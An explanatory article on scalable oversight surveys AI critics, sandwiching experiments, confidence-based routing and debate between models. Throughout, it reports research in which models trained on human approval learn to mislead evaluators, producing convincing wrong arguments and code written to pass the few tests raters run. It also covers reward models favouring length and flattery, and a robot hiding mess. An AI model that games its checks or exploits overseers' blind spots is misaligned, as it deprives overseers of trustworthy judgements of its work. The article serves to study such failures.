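# Using AI helpers to oversee stronger AI, and what a human can still check

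## What does a human overseer need help with?

Scalable oversight is the area of AI safety research that studies how people can judge the work of AI systems that know more, or can do more, than they do. Much of the research is on using other AI systems as assistants, where one model produces an answer, another searches it for mistakes, and a person decides what to do with it. People already need this kind of help every day in programming. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code.

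Suppose an engineer asks a model to repair a fault in the login system of a large website. The model writes four thousand lines of code across sixty files, runs its own tests and submits the change for approval. It is a better programmer than the engineer. Before accepting or rejecting the change, the engineer has to find out whether the code does what they asked for and whether it also does harm, such as leaving a hole that would let a stranger log in. To check this thoroughly, they need to understand the surrounding code, the tests the model ran and the tests it left out.

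The engineer is the overseer, the person (or weaker model standing in for a person) who must judge another model's work. The model that wrote the code is the subject model. A helper model assists the overseer, for example by criticising the code, arguing about it, summarising it or flagging suspicious lines.

Engineers in this position may lack time, skill or both. If a careful reading of one change takes an eight-hour day and the model submits twenty such changes a day, an engineer has only twenty-four minutes for each. *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, an essay from the online forum LessWrong, treats lack of time as the central case. In its account, people could understand any single action of the AI if they studied it for long enough, but there are so many actions that they have to limit the labour they spend on each, and they miss anything too subtle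 to catch within that limit. On that view, a helper is useful because it reduces the labour needed to reach a judgement of a given quality. Delay matters too, since an agent that waits a day for every approval does little work.

A lack of skill is harder to fix than a lack of time. Another week of reading does not help an engineer who has never heard of the kind of attack that the code permits. The essay grants that the distinction disappears for sufficiently subtle actions, because no project would have the resources to investigate them. Bodkin and colleagues expect the volume of output to overwhelm reviewers long before AI writes code that experts cannot understand. They quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who says, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." One researcher's remark is weak evidence about an industry, but Selsam is describing code that he mostly doesn't read, rather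 than code that he reads and can't understand.

### When checking is easier than producing

Using a helper makes sense only if judging an answer with its help takes less work than producing the answer. Some answers are much easier to check than to produce, even without help. A person who could never solve a hard Sudoku can check a completed grid in a few minutes by confirming that every row, column and box holds the digits 1 to 9 and that the printed clues are unchanged. Similarly, finding the factors of 8,051 by trying the prime numbers in turn takes twenty-three divisions, the last of them by 83, but checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. The difference grows with the size of the number. For a number of *n* digits, trial division can take on the order of 10^(*n*/2) steps, and schoolbook multiplication on the order of *n*².

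Computer scientists describe this gap with two classes of yes-or-no problems. P contains the problems that an algorithm can solve quickly, and NP contains those for which an algorithm can quickly check a proposed proof that the answer is yes. Most computer scientists believe, though nobody has proved, that NP contains problems outside P. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a research plan from Google DeepMind, uses the two classes as an analogy for the move from asking people to demonstrate good behaviour to asking them to evaluate a model's attempts. Some problems are harder than anything in NP, and by the same analogy, some AI outputs may be too difficult for a person even to evaluate.

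The definition of NP guarantees a short proof when the answer is "yes", but not when it is "no". An engineer can prove that code has a security hole by showing the faulty line and an input that exploits it. There is usually no short proof that the code has no security hole, but the decision to accept the code depends on that claim. Many proposals therefore have the helper look for flaws. A critique is a helper's statement of what is wrong with an output, which the overseer can then check. The DeepMind plan gives the example of a legal contract several thousand pages long. Expert lawyers would need a very long time to verify the whole contract, but if a helper points to a flaw in a few lines, they can check it quickly. If the helper finds nothing, the lawyers learn less, since the contract may be sound or the helper may have missed something.

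Checking a forecast is nearly as hard as making one. If a model puts the chance of a recession within five years at 30%, the ground truth (the correct answer, known by some independent means) is available only long after the decision that depended on the forecast, and a single outcome cannot show whether 30% was the right figure. A model's verdict on a long report is hard to check because it depends on the whole text. If the model says that an eight-hundred-page inquiry on balance supports a minister, an overseer who wants to know what the verdict left out has to do the reading they had hoped to hand over. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) lists book summaries, complex code and weather prediction among the tasks that are hard to evaluate. For code, automatic tests settle whether a program gives the right results on the inputs that somebody thought to test, but the overseer has to judge everything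 else.

### How a verdict changes a model

The harm a wrong verdict does depends on how people use it, and one use is training models. A neural network is a long calculation divided among many simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its own numbers, called weights, then adds the results and passes on the sum, commonly after replacing a negative sum with zero. For example, a unit with the weights 0.5 and −1 that receives 2 and 0.5 computes 1 − 0.5 and passes on 0.5. If it receives 1 and 1, it computes −0.5 and passes on 0. These intermediate results are called activations. After training, the weights stay fixed, while the activations change with each input. A large language model has billions of weights, and its calculation ends in a probability for every possible next piece of text.

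Training adjusts a network's weights in many small steps, each meant to slightly reduce some measure of error. In imitation training, the error measures how poorly the network predicted text that people wrote. If the network gave a probability of 0.25 to the word the person used, the error is the negative natural logarithm of 0.25, about 1.39. Raising the probability to 0.5 lowers the error to 0.69. Developers do this first with enormous collections of text and often again with a smaller set of example answers that people wrote for the purpose. These answers are expensive to produce, and they don't compare better answers with worse ones. People also can't write examples of work that is beyond their ability.

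In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge answers instead of writing them. Raters compare the model's answers to the same request and choose the one they prefer. Developers then train a second network, the reward model, to give each answer a score that predicts the raters' choices. In the common version, the predicted chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(*a* − *b*)), where *a* and *b* are the two scores, so a one-point lead means a 73% chance. Finally, the developers adjust the original model's weights so that its answers get higher scores.

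The engineer's verdict on the login code can therefore be used both to decide whether that change goes into the product and as a training signal that makes the model more or less likely to write such code again. A mistaken decision about one change may do little harm or may allow a break-in. For a training signal, the pattern of mistakes matters more than any single mistake. If raters wrongly approve one bad change in ten, at random, good code still gets more approval on average, so training still favours it. But if their mistakes cluster on changes that come with long, reassuring explanations, those explanations raise the score, and the model learns to write them whatever the quality of the code.

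Something close to this happens in practice. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes how reward models have a documented bias towards longer answers, and suggests that raters who are tired, or who cannot evaluate the content, may judge quality by length instead. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) warn more generally in *Human-AI Complementarity* that when a model's abilities exceed the raters' ability to evaluate it, feedback can reward answers that only look good, including misleading statements and flattery.

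Training can tolerate a fair number of missed faults if they are not systematic. According to the DeepMind plan, a checker that misses a certain bad behaviour half the time would probably still flag it often enough to train the behaviour away. The same checker is much less reassuring when the engineer is about to approve a single irreversible action. When a checker is used for decisions, a high false alarm rate (the share of acceptable items it wrongly flags) also delays good work and wastes reviewers' time.

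The two uses can interfere with each other. When a developer trains a model against a checker and the checker stops finding faults, the model may have improved, or it may have learned to misbehave in ways the checker cannot detect. The DeepMind plan therefore recommends using different techniques for training and for assurance. For example, developers might keep a tool for inspecting the model's activations out of training so that the tool's findings remain informative.

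### Scalable and amplified oversight

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) lists scalable oversight among five practical research problems. The problem is how to make a system respect the parts of its objective that are impractical to evaluate often during training. The paper's example is an office-cleaning robot that should throw away stray sweet wrappers but set aside stray mobile phones. Asking the staff whether they have lost anything would test this, but the robot cannot ask after every item. Its designers therefore use signals that are easier to check, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor, but a robot can satisfy that one by hiding the mess under a rug. The people in this example can judge the robot's work, but they cannot do so often.

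*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) later defined the problem in terms of the overseer's abilities, as supervising systems that "potentially outperform us on most skills relevant to the task". Supervision can take the form of labels, reward signals or critiques, and it has to remain reliable after models reach roughly human-level performance, even when a model is trying to mislead its supervisors. More time alone might not be enough for an overseer in that situation.

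Researchers at Google DeepMind prefer the term "amplified oversight" to "scalable oversight". They aim for feedback on a single output that is as good as a person could give with an understanding of all the reasons the system produced it and unlimited ability to reflect on the right decision. *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, the team's 2024 summary, explains that this aim does not necessarily include scaling to large numbers of situations, as in monitoring. Jain and colleagues avoid "scalable" for the same reason. Under the DeepMind plan, cheaper AI judges handle the large number of cases and should refer uncertain cases to a more expensive and more reliable process.

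The LessWrong essay focuses on the large number of ordinary actions, while the DeepMind definition starts from one output and an ideal judge. The engineer with twenty changes a day needs help both with the volume and with judging each change. The ideal may also be unattainable for some outputs. The plan acknowledges that a system may act on a statistical pattern in a huge body of data, or on a concept learned from experience, that has no short description in words.

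### What the overseer can use as evidence

The most familiar evidence is the output itself and arguments about it. The engineer can read the code, ask a helper for a critique, or set up a debate in which two models argue for opposing answers. But a person who cannot judge the code may be no better at judging an argument about it, and a false argument can be more persuasive than a true one.

The overseer can also question the subject model directly, for example by asking whether a change lets anyone log in without a password. However, a model that learned from human answers may act as a human simulator, which gives the answer a person with the same evidence would believe, even when its own calculation points to a different one. Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and the overseer can use that text as evidence too. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025),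 by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, recommends monitoring this reasoning for signs of an intent to misbehave, but acknowledges that this will miss some misbehaviour, as all other known oversight methods do.

The third source is the calculation itself. A developer who holds the weights can record every activation that occurred while the model wrote the login code, and this record includes whatever the model left out of its explanation. But it consists of billions of unlabelled numbers. As Judge, Nitzberg and Russell put it in a remark quoted by Bodkin and colleagues, the behaviour they produce is not "legible (yet) by examining the program code and its massive array of tuned parameters".

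## Do AI critics and advisers make human judges more accurate?

Researchers can measure whether a helper improves an overseer's verdicts only if they know which verdicts are right, and nobody knows that for the tasks that matter most for oversight. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, an AI safety researcher, proposed studying the problem on easier tasks with a design called sandwiching. Experimenters pick a task at which a model is more capable than a typical person but less capable than an expert. Non-experts then try to get reliable work out of the model without help from experts or anything experts have written on the subject. Experts take part only at the end, when they provide the correct answers and grade the results.

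Medical advice is one of Cotra's examples. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, had memorised far more medical research than any one doctor, along with outdated research and uninformed social media posts. The test would be whether people with no medical training could get it to give only sound advice. For instance, they might ask each question in many different ways and keep only the answers it gave every time with consistent reasons. They would be in much the same position as people overseeing a model more capable than any expert, except that doctors could tell them afterwards where they had gone wrong. If a method kept passing tests like this at the first attempt, on many different tasks, people would have some reason to trust it on tasks that have no experts.

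Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version of the experiment in 2022. Their participants could chat with the model but not retrain it, and the answer keys of two existing tests stood in for the experts. The tests were MMLU, which has multiple-choice exam questions from high-school to professional level, and QuALITY, which has multiple-choice questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words. Reading such a story takes 15 to 30 minutes, but participants had only five minutes. Each test had five paid participants, who answered 100 questions with the model's help and then another 100 without it. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

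| | MMLU | Timed QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Model alone, using the best of 20 written-out lines of reasoning | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| People with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Weighted vote of four people with the model | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

People using the model scored higher than people or the model alone, and about ten points above the model's best score. They also found ways to check its answers. Some asked the model about each answer option in a separate true-or-false question, clearing the conversation in between so that earlier replies could not influence later ones. On QuALITY, several asked for a quotation that contained the answer and then looked for it in the story.

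But the model also made people overconfident. On MMLU, their average confidence rose from 54% to 80%, while their accuracy with the model was 75%. The participants' combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99% on 84 of the 100 MMLU questions, but it was right on only 81% of those. If an overseer approved actions based on such votes, about one in five near-certain approvals would be a mistake.

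The experiment was small, and two of its features make the result hard to apply to real oversight. First, participants saw the correct answer after every question, so they could learn which of their methods worked. No overseer of a superhuman model will have that advantage, though it may not have mattered much here, as accuracy rose by only 0.7 points between the first and second halves of the work. Second, the researchers excluded the best participant in each group because these two people scored 84% and 89% on their own, too high to count as the non-experts the design requires. The exclusion is reasonable, but it removes the people the model was least likely to help.

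### Knowing when to defer

This kind of gain can occur without anyone catching the model in a mistake. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) re-examined the experiment's transcripts and suggested that many participants had followed a simple rule on MMLU, answering the question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise accepting the model's answer.

A short calculation estimates how much the rule could raise the participants' scores. On MMLU's four-option questions, a person who knows 43% of the answers and guesses the rest will score about 57%, which is what the participants scored alone. Suppose this person instead accepts the model's answer wherever they would have guessed, and the model is right on 57% of those questions, as it is overall. Their score rises to 43 + 0.57 × 57, or about 75.5%. With the model, the participants scored 75.4%. For timed QuALITY,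 the same calculation gives about 72%, but the participants reached 76.8%, so something else may have helped them there. The calculation assumes that people can tell exactly which answers they know, so the close match on MMLU is partly luck.

The transcripts offer some support for this explanation. On MMLU, participants who ended with the right answer had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who ended with a wrong one. Accuracy was highest when they sent none. If cross-examining the model had produced the gain, longer conversations would probably have ended in the right answer more often. But harder questions probably also lead to longer conversations, so the pattern fits the explanation without proving it. Recchia and colleagues found no such relationship on QuALITY, and they doubt that the rule would have helped there, because participants had no time to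 read the stories and so knew few answers on their own.

Following this rule usefully combines two sources of knowledge, but it isn't oversight. As the model improves, the person has less information that the model lacks, and so defers to it more often. Eventually the pair is exactly as accurate as the model and makes all the same mistakes.

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments with questions that participants probably couldn't answer alone. In the first, 192 people discussed difficult two-option questions with GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model. The model alone was right 75% of the time. People who talked to it were right 69% of the time, so their own judgement made the answers significantly worse. Another group also read the model's arguments for both options and scored 73%, which was not significantly different from the model alone.

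The main experiment gave people far more opportunity to check the AI's answers. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom each worked through 48 two-option questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they first estimated how likely each option was to be correct, then read an answer by GPT-4. They had been told that its answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and it was right on 36 of the 48. They then spent about twenty minutes researching the question online without AI and gave a final probability. Half of them also received six suggestions from GPT-4 about what to look up to test its answer.

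The suggestions did not make people more accurate. People who had them answered 73% of the questions correctly, compared with 74% for people without them, a difference that could easily be chance. In the first of two waves of participants, those with the suggestions did significantly worse. Accepting GPT-4's answer every time would have scored 75%, so twenty minutes of research per question did not improve on that.

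This seems to be because people's research mostly strengthened their belief in whatever GPT-4 had said. Their confidence in its answer rose after they read it and again after they did their research, even on the twelve questions where the answer was wrong. It rose less on those questions than on the others, so the research helped them a little to tell right answers from wrong ones, but not enough to turn them against a wrong answer. Many wrote that they had become more confident because they had found nothing that contradicted the AI. One participant, unable to resolve a legal question, wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided."

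Recchia and colleagues interpret this as confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. The study cannot quite establish that, because everyone saw GPT-4's answer before starting their research and there was no comparison group that researched the question first. It is also reasonable to become a little more confident in a claim after finding nothing that contradicts it, provided that the search was likely to turn up a contradiction. Here it often was not, since experts judged that only 39% of GPT-4's suggestions for the questions it had got wrong were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

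The study tested weak forms of help from an old model on two-option questions, and Recchia and colleagues say that their results show little about stronger methods. They do set a standard for those methods, which is to do better than open consultancy, where the judge reads the model's own answer and its argument for it. They knew of no public test in which human judges had beaten that standard with a leading model as the consultant.

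### Training a critic

A critic points out a particular fault, which the overseer can check, whereas an adviser that supplies an answer makes it easy to defer. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) built an early critic at OpenAI, described in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. They paid people to write short summaries of some aspect of a story or article, and trained a model to imitate these summaries. People then wrote critiques of the model's summaries, and the researchers trained a new model to both summarize and critique.

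In one example, a passage describes a quiet king who goes adventuring, and at the end the narrator addresses him as "Minecraft Steve". The model summarises the setting as a medieval kingdom. The critique is that the answer should mention that the setting is a video game. A rater who had skimmed the passage could easily miss this, but could confirm it by reading the last line.

With the critic's help, raters found about 50% more flaws in summaries. Saunders and colleagues also had people write deliberately misleading summaries, each with a known flaw, and raters found that flaw 50% more often with help. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques. Their summaries were also harder to criticise, but their skill as critics improved at a similar rate.

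The same model learned a third task, judging whether a summary had any flaw. Its score was the probability it gave to "yes" divided by the total it gave to "yes" and "no", so 0.6 for "yes" and 0.2 for "no" would give a score of 0.75. The researchers compared how well models detected flaws with how well they explained them, and found no clear trend of explanation catching up with detection as models grew. This suggests that even large models have relevant knowledge that they cannot or do not put into a critique. Researchers use the term "latent knowledge" for information that a model uses internally but may not state. It matters to an overseer because a critic that reports no flaws may still have detected one.

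Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), also at OpenAI, trained a critic for computer code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. The critic, CriticGPT, was a version of GPT-4 trained on people's ratings of critiques, using the kind of reinforcement learning from human feedback that produces chat models. But a person who cannot find the faults in a program may not be able to tell a good critique of it from a bad one, so the researchers planted the faults themselves, in the following steps.

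1. A contractor takes code that ChatGPT wrote and edits it to introduce a subtle bug. They write down what the bug is, as if they had found it in a review.
2. The contractor runs an existing critic on the altered code three times and checks that it misses the bug at least once, which discourages easy bugs.
3. The contractor compares several critiques of the altered code and rates each from 1 to 7. The ratings cover whether the critique caught the planted bug, whether it left out any other serious problem, whether it invented problems or raised trivial ones, and how helpful it was overall.
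4. The researchers train a reward model to predict the overall ratings, and then train the critic to score well with the reward model.

Raters agreed with one another more often when they had a description of a bug planted in the code. Critics trained on unaltered code performed worse than those trained on code with planted bugs.

McAleese and colleagues compared CriticGPT with contractors from the pool that trained ChatGPT, who reviewed the same code. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and took a median of fifty minutes per example. CriticGPT caught many more of the planted bugs, and raters preferred its critiques more than 80% of the time. Raters preferred its critiques in 63% of cases when the bugs were ones that ChatGPT had made itself and a person had already noticed. The lower figure is probably the better guide to everyday use, since planted bugs closely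 resemble the ones that CriticGPT trained on. McAleese and colleagues add that some people could surely outperform CriticGPT. The contractors wrote short reviews and sometimes did not know the software library used in the code.

A critic can catch more bugs by raising more complaints, but some of the extra complaints will be false. An invented bug wastes the reviewer's time and may lead them to change code that worked. McAleese and colleagues let the user adjust this trade-off through a number, *λ*. Their system generates 28 candidate critiques of a program and chooses the one with the highest value of *r* + *λn*, where *r* is the reward model's score and *n* is the number of passages the critique marks as faulty. Suppose one critique scores 2.0 and marks three passages, and another scores 1.4 and marks six. With *λ* at 0.1 the totals are 2.3 and 2.0, so the system picks the first critique.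 With *λ* at 0.3 they are 2.9 and 3.2, so it picks the second. A reviewer might want the higher setting for the login code from the previous section, where a missed security flaw could let a stranger in, but the lower setting would be enough for code that formats a report.

Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques improved them mainly by removing false complaints. They often deleted comments and less often added their own. The edited critiques caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did alone, with fewer invented problems, and were more thorough than critiques people wrote without help. This filtering depends on the person being able to tell a true complaint from a false one, and it can't catch bugs that the critic never mentions.

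Both of these projects measured how many flaws people found, not whether they reached the right verdict. McAleese and colleagues tested CriticGPT on two sets of programs, all of which had known bugs. An engineer also needs to know the critic's false alarm rate, which a test on faulty code alone cannot measure.

### Dividing the work by confidence

In most of these experiments, the person judges every item, including those on which the model is nearly always right. This tends to waste the model's advantage. Recchia and colleagues cite a review by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023, in which people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. When the AI was the better judge, adding a person usually made the judgments less accurate than the AI's own.

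One approach is to send people only the items they are likely to judge better than the AI. Suppose an AI rater checks 100 statements. It is confident about 80 of them and gets 95% of those right (76), but it gets only 60% of the other 20 right (12), for a total of 88. If people with some form of assistance rate those 20 instead and get 75% right (15), the total rises to 91. If the same people rated all 100 statements with 75% accuracy, the total would fall to 75.

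Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried this on a realistic task, checking 1,918 factual sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's chat model. Their AI rater split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected quotations as evidence, reasoned about them and gave a rating. It did this 50 times for each sentence and adopted the most common rating. Its confidence was the share of runs that gave that rating. The ratings treated as correct came from more reliable human raters.

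The AI rater was right on 87.7% of the sentences. Individual ordinary raters, recruited online and working without assistance, were right on 75.1%, and the majority vote of several raters was right on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower, the AI was right on only 60.5%, while the human majority was right on 71.3%. Using human votes for those 280 sentences and the AI's ratings for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, a small but statistically significant improvement on the AI alone.

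The method works only if the AI's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy and people have less difficulty than the AI with the sentences it is unsure about. Jain and colleagues also chose the threshold of 0.62 using the same sentences on which they report the result, so the improvement may be somewhat smaller on new ones. Even with better calibration, some errors would go unchecked. In the invented example, four of the nine remaining errors are on statements about which the AI was confident, so no person looks at them. A model's attempt to deceive its overseers would be more likely to succeed if its false statements were in that group.

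The researchers next tested whether the AI could help people judge the 280 uncertain sentences, on which the AI was less accurate than people. They ran ten versions of the task at the same time, each with a separate group of raters. One group had no assistance, and the others saw different parts of the AI's work, such as its search results, selected quotations, reasoning, rating and confidence. Only the raters who saw the search results and selected quotations, without the AI's reasoning or conclusion, were significantly more accurate than those with no assistance (73.3% compared with 69.3%).

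When the AI's rating was correct, raters who saw the quotations, the reasoning and the rating together were about 85% accurate. When its rating was wrong, they did significantly worse than raters without assistance, a pattern Jain and colleagues call over-reliance. The AI was wrong on about 40% of these sentences, so the losses cancelled out the gains. Raters who saw only the evidence gained less when the AI was right (79.3%, against 71.3% without assistance) but lost nothing when it was wrong (64.0%, against 61.5%). Showing raters two opposing arguments side by side caused no over-reliance, but it also did not improve accuracy, possibly because there was so much text that raters ignored it.

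Evidence should be safer to give a rater than a conclusion, because a quotation from a website may be useful even if the AI drew the wrong conclusion from it. The QuALITY participants who asked for quotations were using the model in much the same way. When the AI gives a rating instead, the rater can only accept or reject it, and a rater who doesn't know the answer has little basis for rejecting it.

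Accuracy rose again in a follow-up with more ratings per sentence. The majority vote of raters who saw the evidence was right on 84.5% of the uncertain sentences. Combining their votes with the AI's ratings on the rest gave 91.3% accuracy overall, compared with 89.3% with unassisted raters. Some of this improvement may come from practice, because people from the earlier rounds could take part again.

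Practice had made raters more accurate by the last round, when unassisted raters from the same pool were individually right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1% at the start. Dividing the work by confidence still helped, giving 90.3% overall, but showing people the evidence no longer made a measurable difference. Showing them the AI's full output with its rating and confidence now made them significantly less accurate. Jain and colleagues conclude that developers will have to keep adjusting the form of assistance as both raters and models improve. A developer who tests an assistant on beginners may therefore learn little about how it affects experienced reviewers.

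### Answers that train on human approval

A model trained on human verdicts can improve its score by being right more often or by being more convincing when it is wrong. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tried to measure the second effect on real people.

Wen and colleagues took a small model for each of two tasks and trained it further with reinforcement learning, using a reward that stood in for human approval. In the first task, the model answered a two-option question about a QuALITY story and argued for its answer. They tried two reward models for this task, one trained on people's judgements of such arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot answers. In the second task, the model wrote a program to solve a problem from APPS, a collection of programming challenges. Here the model was rewarded when its program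 passed the two simplest tests that came with the problem, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests.

Evaluators then judged answers from before and after this training without knowing which were which. They had three minutes for a story question and ten for a program. They approved the answers from after training more often, by 6 to 14 percentage points depending on the setting, though those answers were hardly more correct. The effect was clearest on wrong answers. For questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, the table shows the percentage of wrong answers that evaluators accepted as correct.

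| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward from judgements of arguments | 41.0 | 65.1 |
| Stories, reward from general preferences | 46.7 | 70.2 |
| Programs | 29.6 | 47.9 |

The evaluators' effort did not drop after the model's training. They used their full three minutes on the stories both before and after, and on the programs they spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests after training. The model's wrong arguments about stories had become more consistent, with invented evidence that sounded more plausible. Its wrong programs had become harder to read and better at passing simple tests. In one case, a program written after training passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 27% of the problem's full set. The earlier program for the same problem passed 58% of the full set but tended to fail the evaluator's first test, and its tidy structure made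 the error easy to find.

Researchers dispute whether ordinary training would have this effect. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code behind the experiment and found that the software cut the stories so short during training that 86 to 88% of the extracts lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward model did not see the story at all. The model that produced the answers could therefore rarely learn to answer correctly, and the reward model could not identify correct answers, so training could only make the answers more persuasive. When Chandna, Fluri and Carroll repeated the training, the model ended up giving the same letter, always A or always B, for about 98% of questions.

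They then fixed the set-up for one of the two story settings. With a newer model, written-out reasoning and the full story available to both the model and the reward model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they withheld the full story again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. It did not fall as the reward rose, whereas it had fallen in their repeat of the original training, so the newer model or the written-out reasoning must explain part of the difference.

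Wen and colleagues replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, a version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong. They said that shortening texts is common in widely used training software, and that they had deliberately withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long source. The second point has some merit, because a rater who cannot consult the facts is in the same position as the reward model, and the experiment shows what a model may learn from such a rater. But Wen and colleagues did not mention either feature in their paper, and they presented the training as standard practice. The experiment also does not represent the case that worries people most, in which the model knows the answer and the overseer does not, because this model usually had no way of knowing the answer either.

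Chandna, Fluri and Carroll did not repeat the study with human evaluators, and they accept that training on human approval can create an incentive to mislead. So the finding that people accepted many more wrong answers from these particular models still stands, but we can infer little from its size about models trained with the relevant information. The programming result is harder to dismiss. The software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged dense code, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect. The model was trained on two simple tests, and people who relied on three to five simple tests of their own then accepted wrong programs from it.

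## Does a debate between two models help a weaker judge?

The people who judged answers for Wen and colleagues heard only the model's argument for its answer, and nobody had a reason to point out what was wrong with it. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed giving the model an opponent with a reason to do so. Their game has five steps.

1. Two models see the same question.
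2. Each gives an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed number.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which model gave the most true and useful information.
5. That model wins. The game is zero-sum, so the loser loses whatever the winner gains.

Developers would train a model by having it debate itself many times, much as programs have learned Go by playing against themselves. After training, users would need only the opening answer from step 2, because the model should have learned to give an answer it can defend.

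The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, a model that expects a capable opponent does best by telling the truth. In one of the paper's examples, the judge asks where to go on holiday. One model, Alice, suggests Alaska, and the other, Bob, suggests Bali. The judge prefers Bali until Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an express service takes two weeks. The debaters have narrowed the decision to whether the passport can arrive in time, so the judge doesn't have to compare beaches, prices and weather.

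### How an opponent shortens the checking

Suppose the question is the sum of 1,024 numbers. The true total is 51,200, but Alice says it is 51,300. The judge has no time for 1,023 additions. Bob has done them and challenges Alice, who must then give a subtotal for each half of the list. The judge will check that the subtotals add up to her total, so she says 25,700 and 25,600. Two correct subtotals cannot add up to a wrong total, so at least one must be wrong. Bob points to the first, and Alice has to split those 512 numbers in the same way. After ten halvings, only one number is left. Alice has by then claimed that it is, for example, 150, and the judge can look at the list and see that it is 50.

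The judge has checked ten additions and one entry. A list of about a million numbers would take twenty halvings. If Alice had given the true total, she could have given true subtotals at every step, and Bob would have lost whichever halves he picked.

The method works only if Bob can tell which subtotal is wrong. If Alice kept her error in one half each time and Bob had to guess which, his chance of following it to the end would be one in 1,024. An honest debater is in much the same position when facing an obfuscated argument, which is a long argument with a fatal error that nobody can efficiently locate. The question must also break down into exact claims, and the judge must be able to check the last one.

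Irving and colleagues use the same halving method to count prime numbers. They also relate debate to the complexity classes P and NP. A judge working alone can answer the questions in P, and a judge who checks one model's proof can answer those in NP. With an opponent, the judge can also answer whether some claim survives every possible reply, and each further turn lets the judge answer questions with one more layer of reply. If the number of turns can grow as a fixed power of the question's length, perfect players can lead the judge to the right answer on every problem in PSPACE. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve using memory limited by a fixed power of the question's length, however long it takes.

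There may be no short proof of whether the first player can force a win in a game of Go with a limited number of turns. But two perfect players can settle the question by playing the game, and a novice can count the score at the end.

This result assumes that both debaters play perfectly, which may take more computing power than any real model has, and that the judge follows an efficient procedure without mistakes. Irving and colleagues present the result as an analogy, and they worry that human judges may not meet the second condition. A judge who already believes a false statement might keep believing it whatever the opposing debater says.

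"AI Safety via Debate" tested debate on MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. The judge was a network trained to name a digit from a few of its inked pixels, chosen at random. Without a debate, it was right 59.4% of the time with six pixels and 48.2% with four. In the debate, two players saw the whole image. One claimed the true digit and the other a false one, and they took turns revealing a pixel to the judge, which then chose between the two claims. The players could not fake a pixel, but they could choose the ones that helped their case.

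The honest player won on 88.9% of images with six pixels and 85.2% with four. The liar had to name its false digit in advance, and it counted as the winner on an image if any of the nine false digits fooled the judge. When the liar didn't have to name a digit and could win if the judge picked any false one, the honest player's win rate fell to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four. Alice's subtotals commit her in the same way, which makes a lie easier to catch than if she could change her story. Many of the successful lies claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9, probably because players could reveal only inked pixels. An honest player couldn't show a blank spot where an 8 would have ink.

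### Debate against a single adviser

By 2023, researchers could run debates in ordinary language and needed a baseline to compare them with. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced one called consultancy. A single consultant argues for one of two answers and the judge asks questions, but nobody argues the other side. The experimenters assign the answer at random, so the consultant defends the wrong one half the time. Michael and colleagues intended this as a worst case of training on human feedback, in which raters cannot tell true answers from false ones.

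The debaters and judges were people, most of them from New York University's debating team. The questions came from QuALITY, the collection of questions about stories used in the earlier experiments. The debaters had read the story, but here the judge could not read it at all. The debaters could show the judge short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. The judge could question the debaters and decided when to stop.

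In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) then replaced the debaters with copies of GPT-4 Turbo. For each turn, the model wrote sixteen arguments and the system kept the one that looked most persuasive. Each debate had three rounds and a total limit of 900 words. The table gives the percentage of questions judges answered correctly in the two studies.

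| | Judge alone | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human debaters, human judges (Michael and colleagues) | not tested | 74 | 84 |
| GPT-4 debaters, human judges (Michael and colleagues) | not tested | 80 | 78 |
| GPT-4 Turbo debaters, human judges (Khan and colleagues) | 60 | 78 | 88 |
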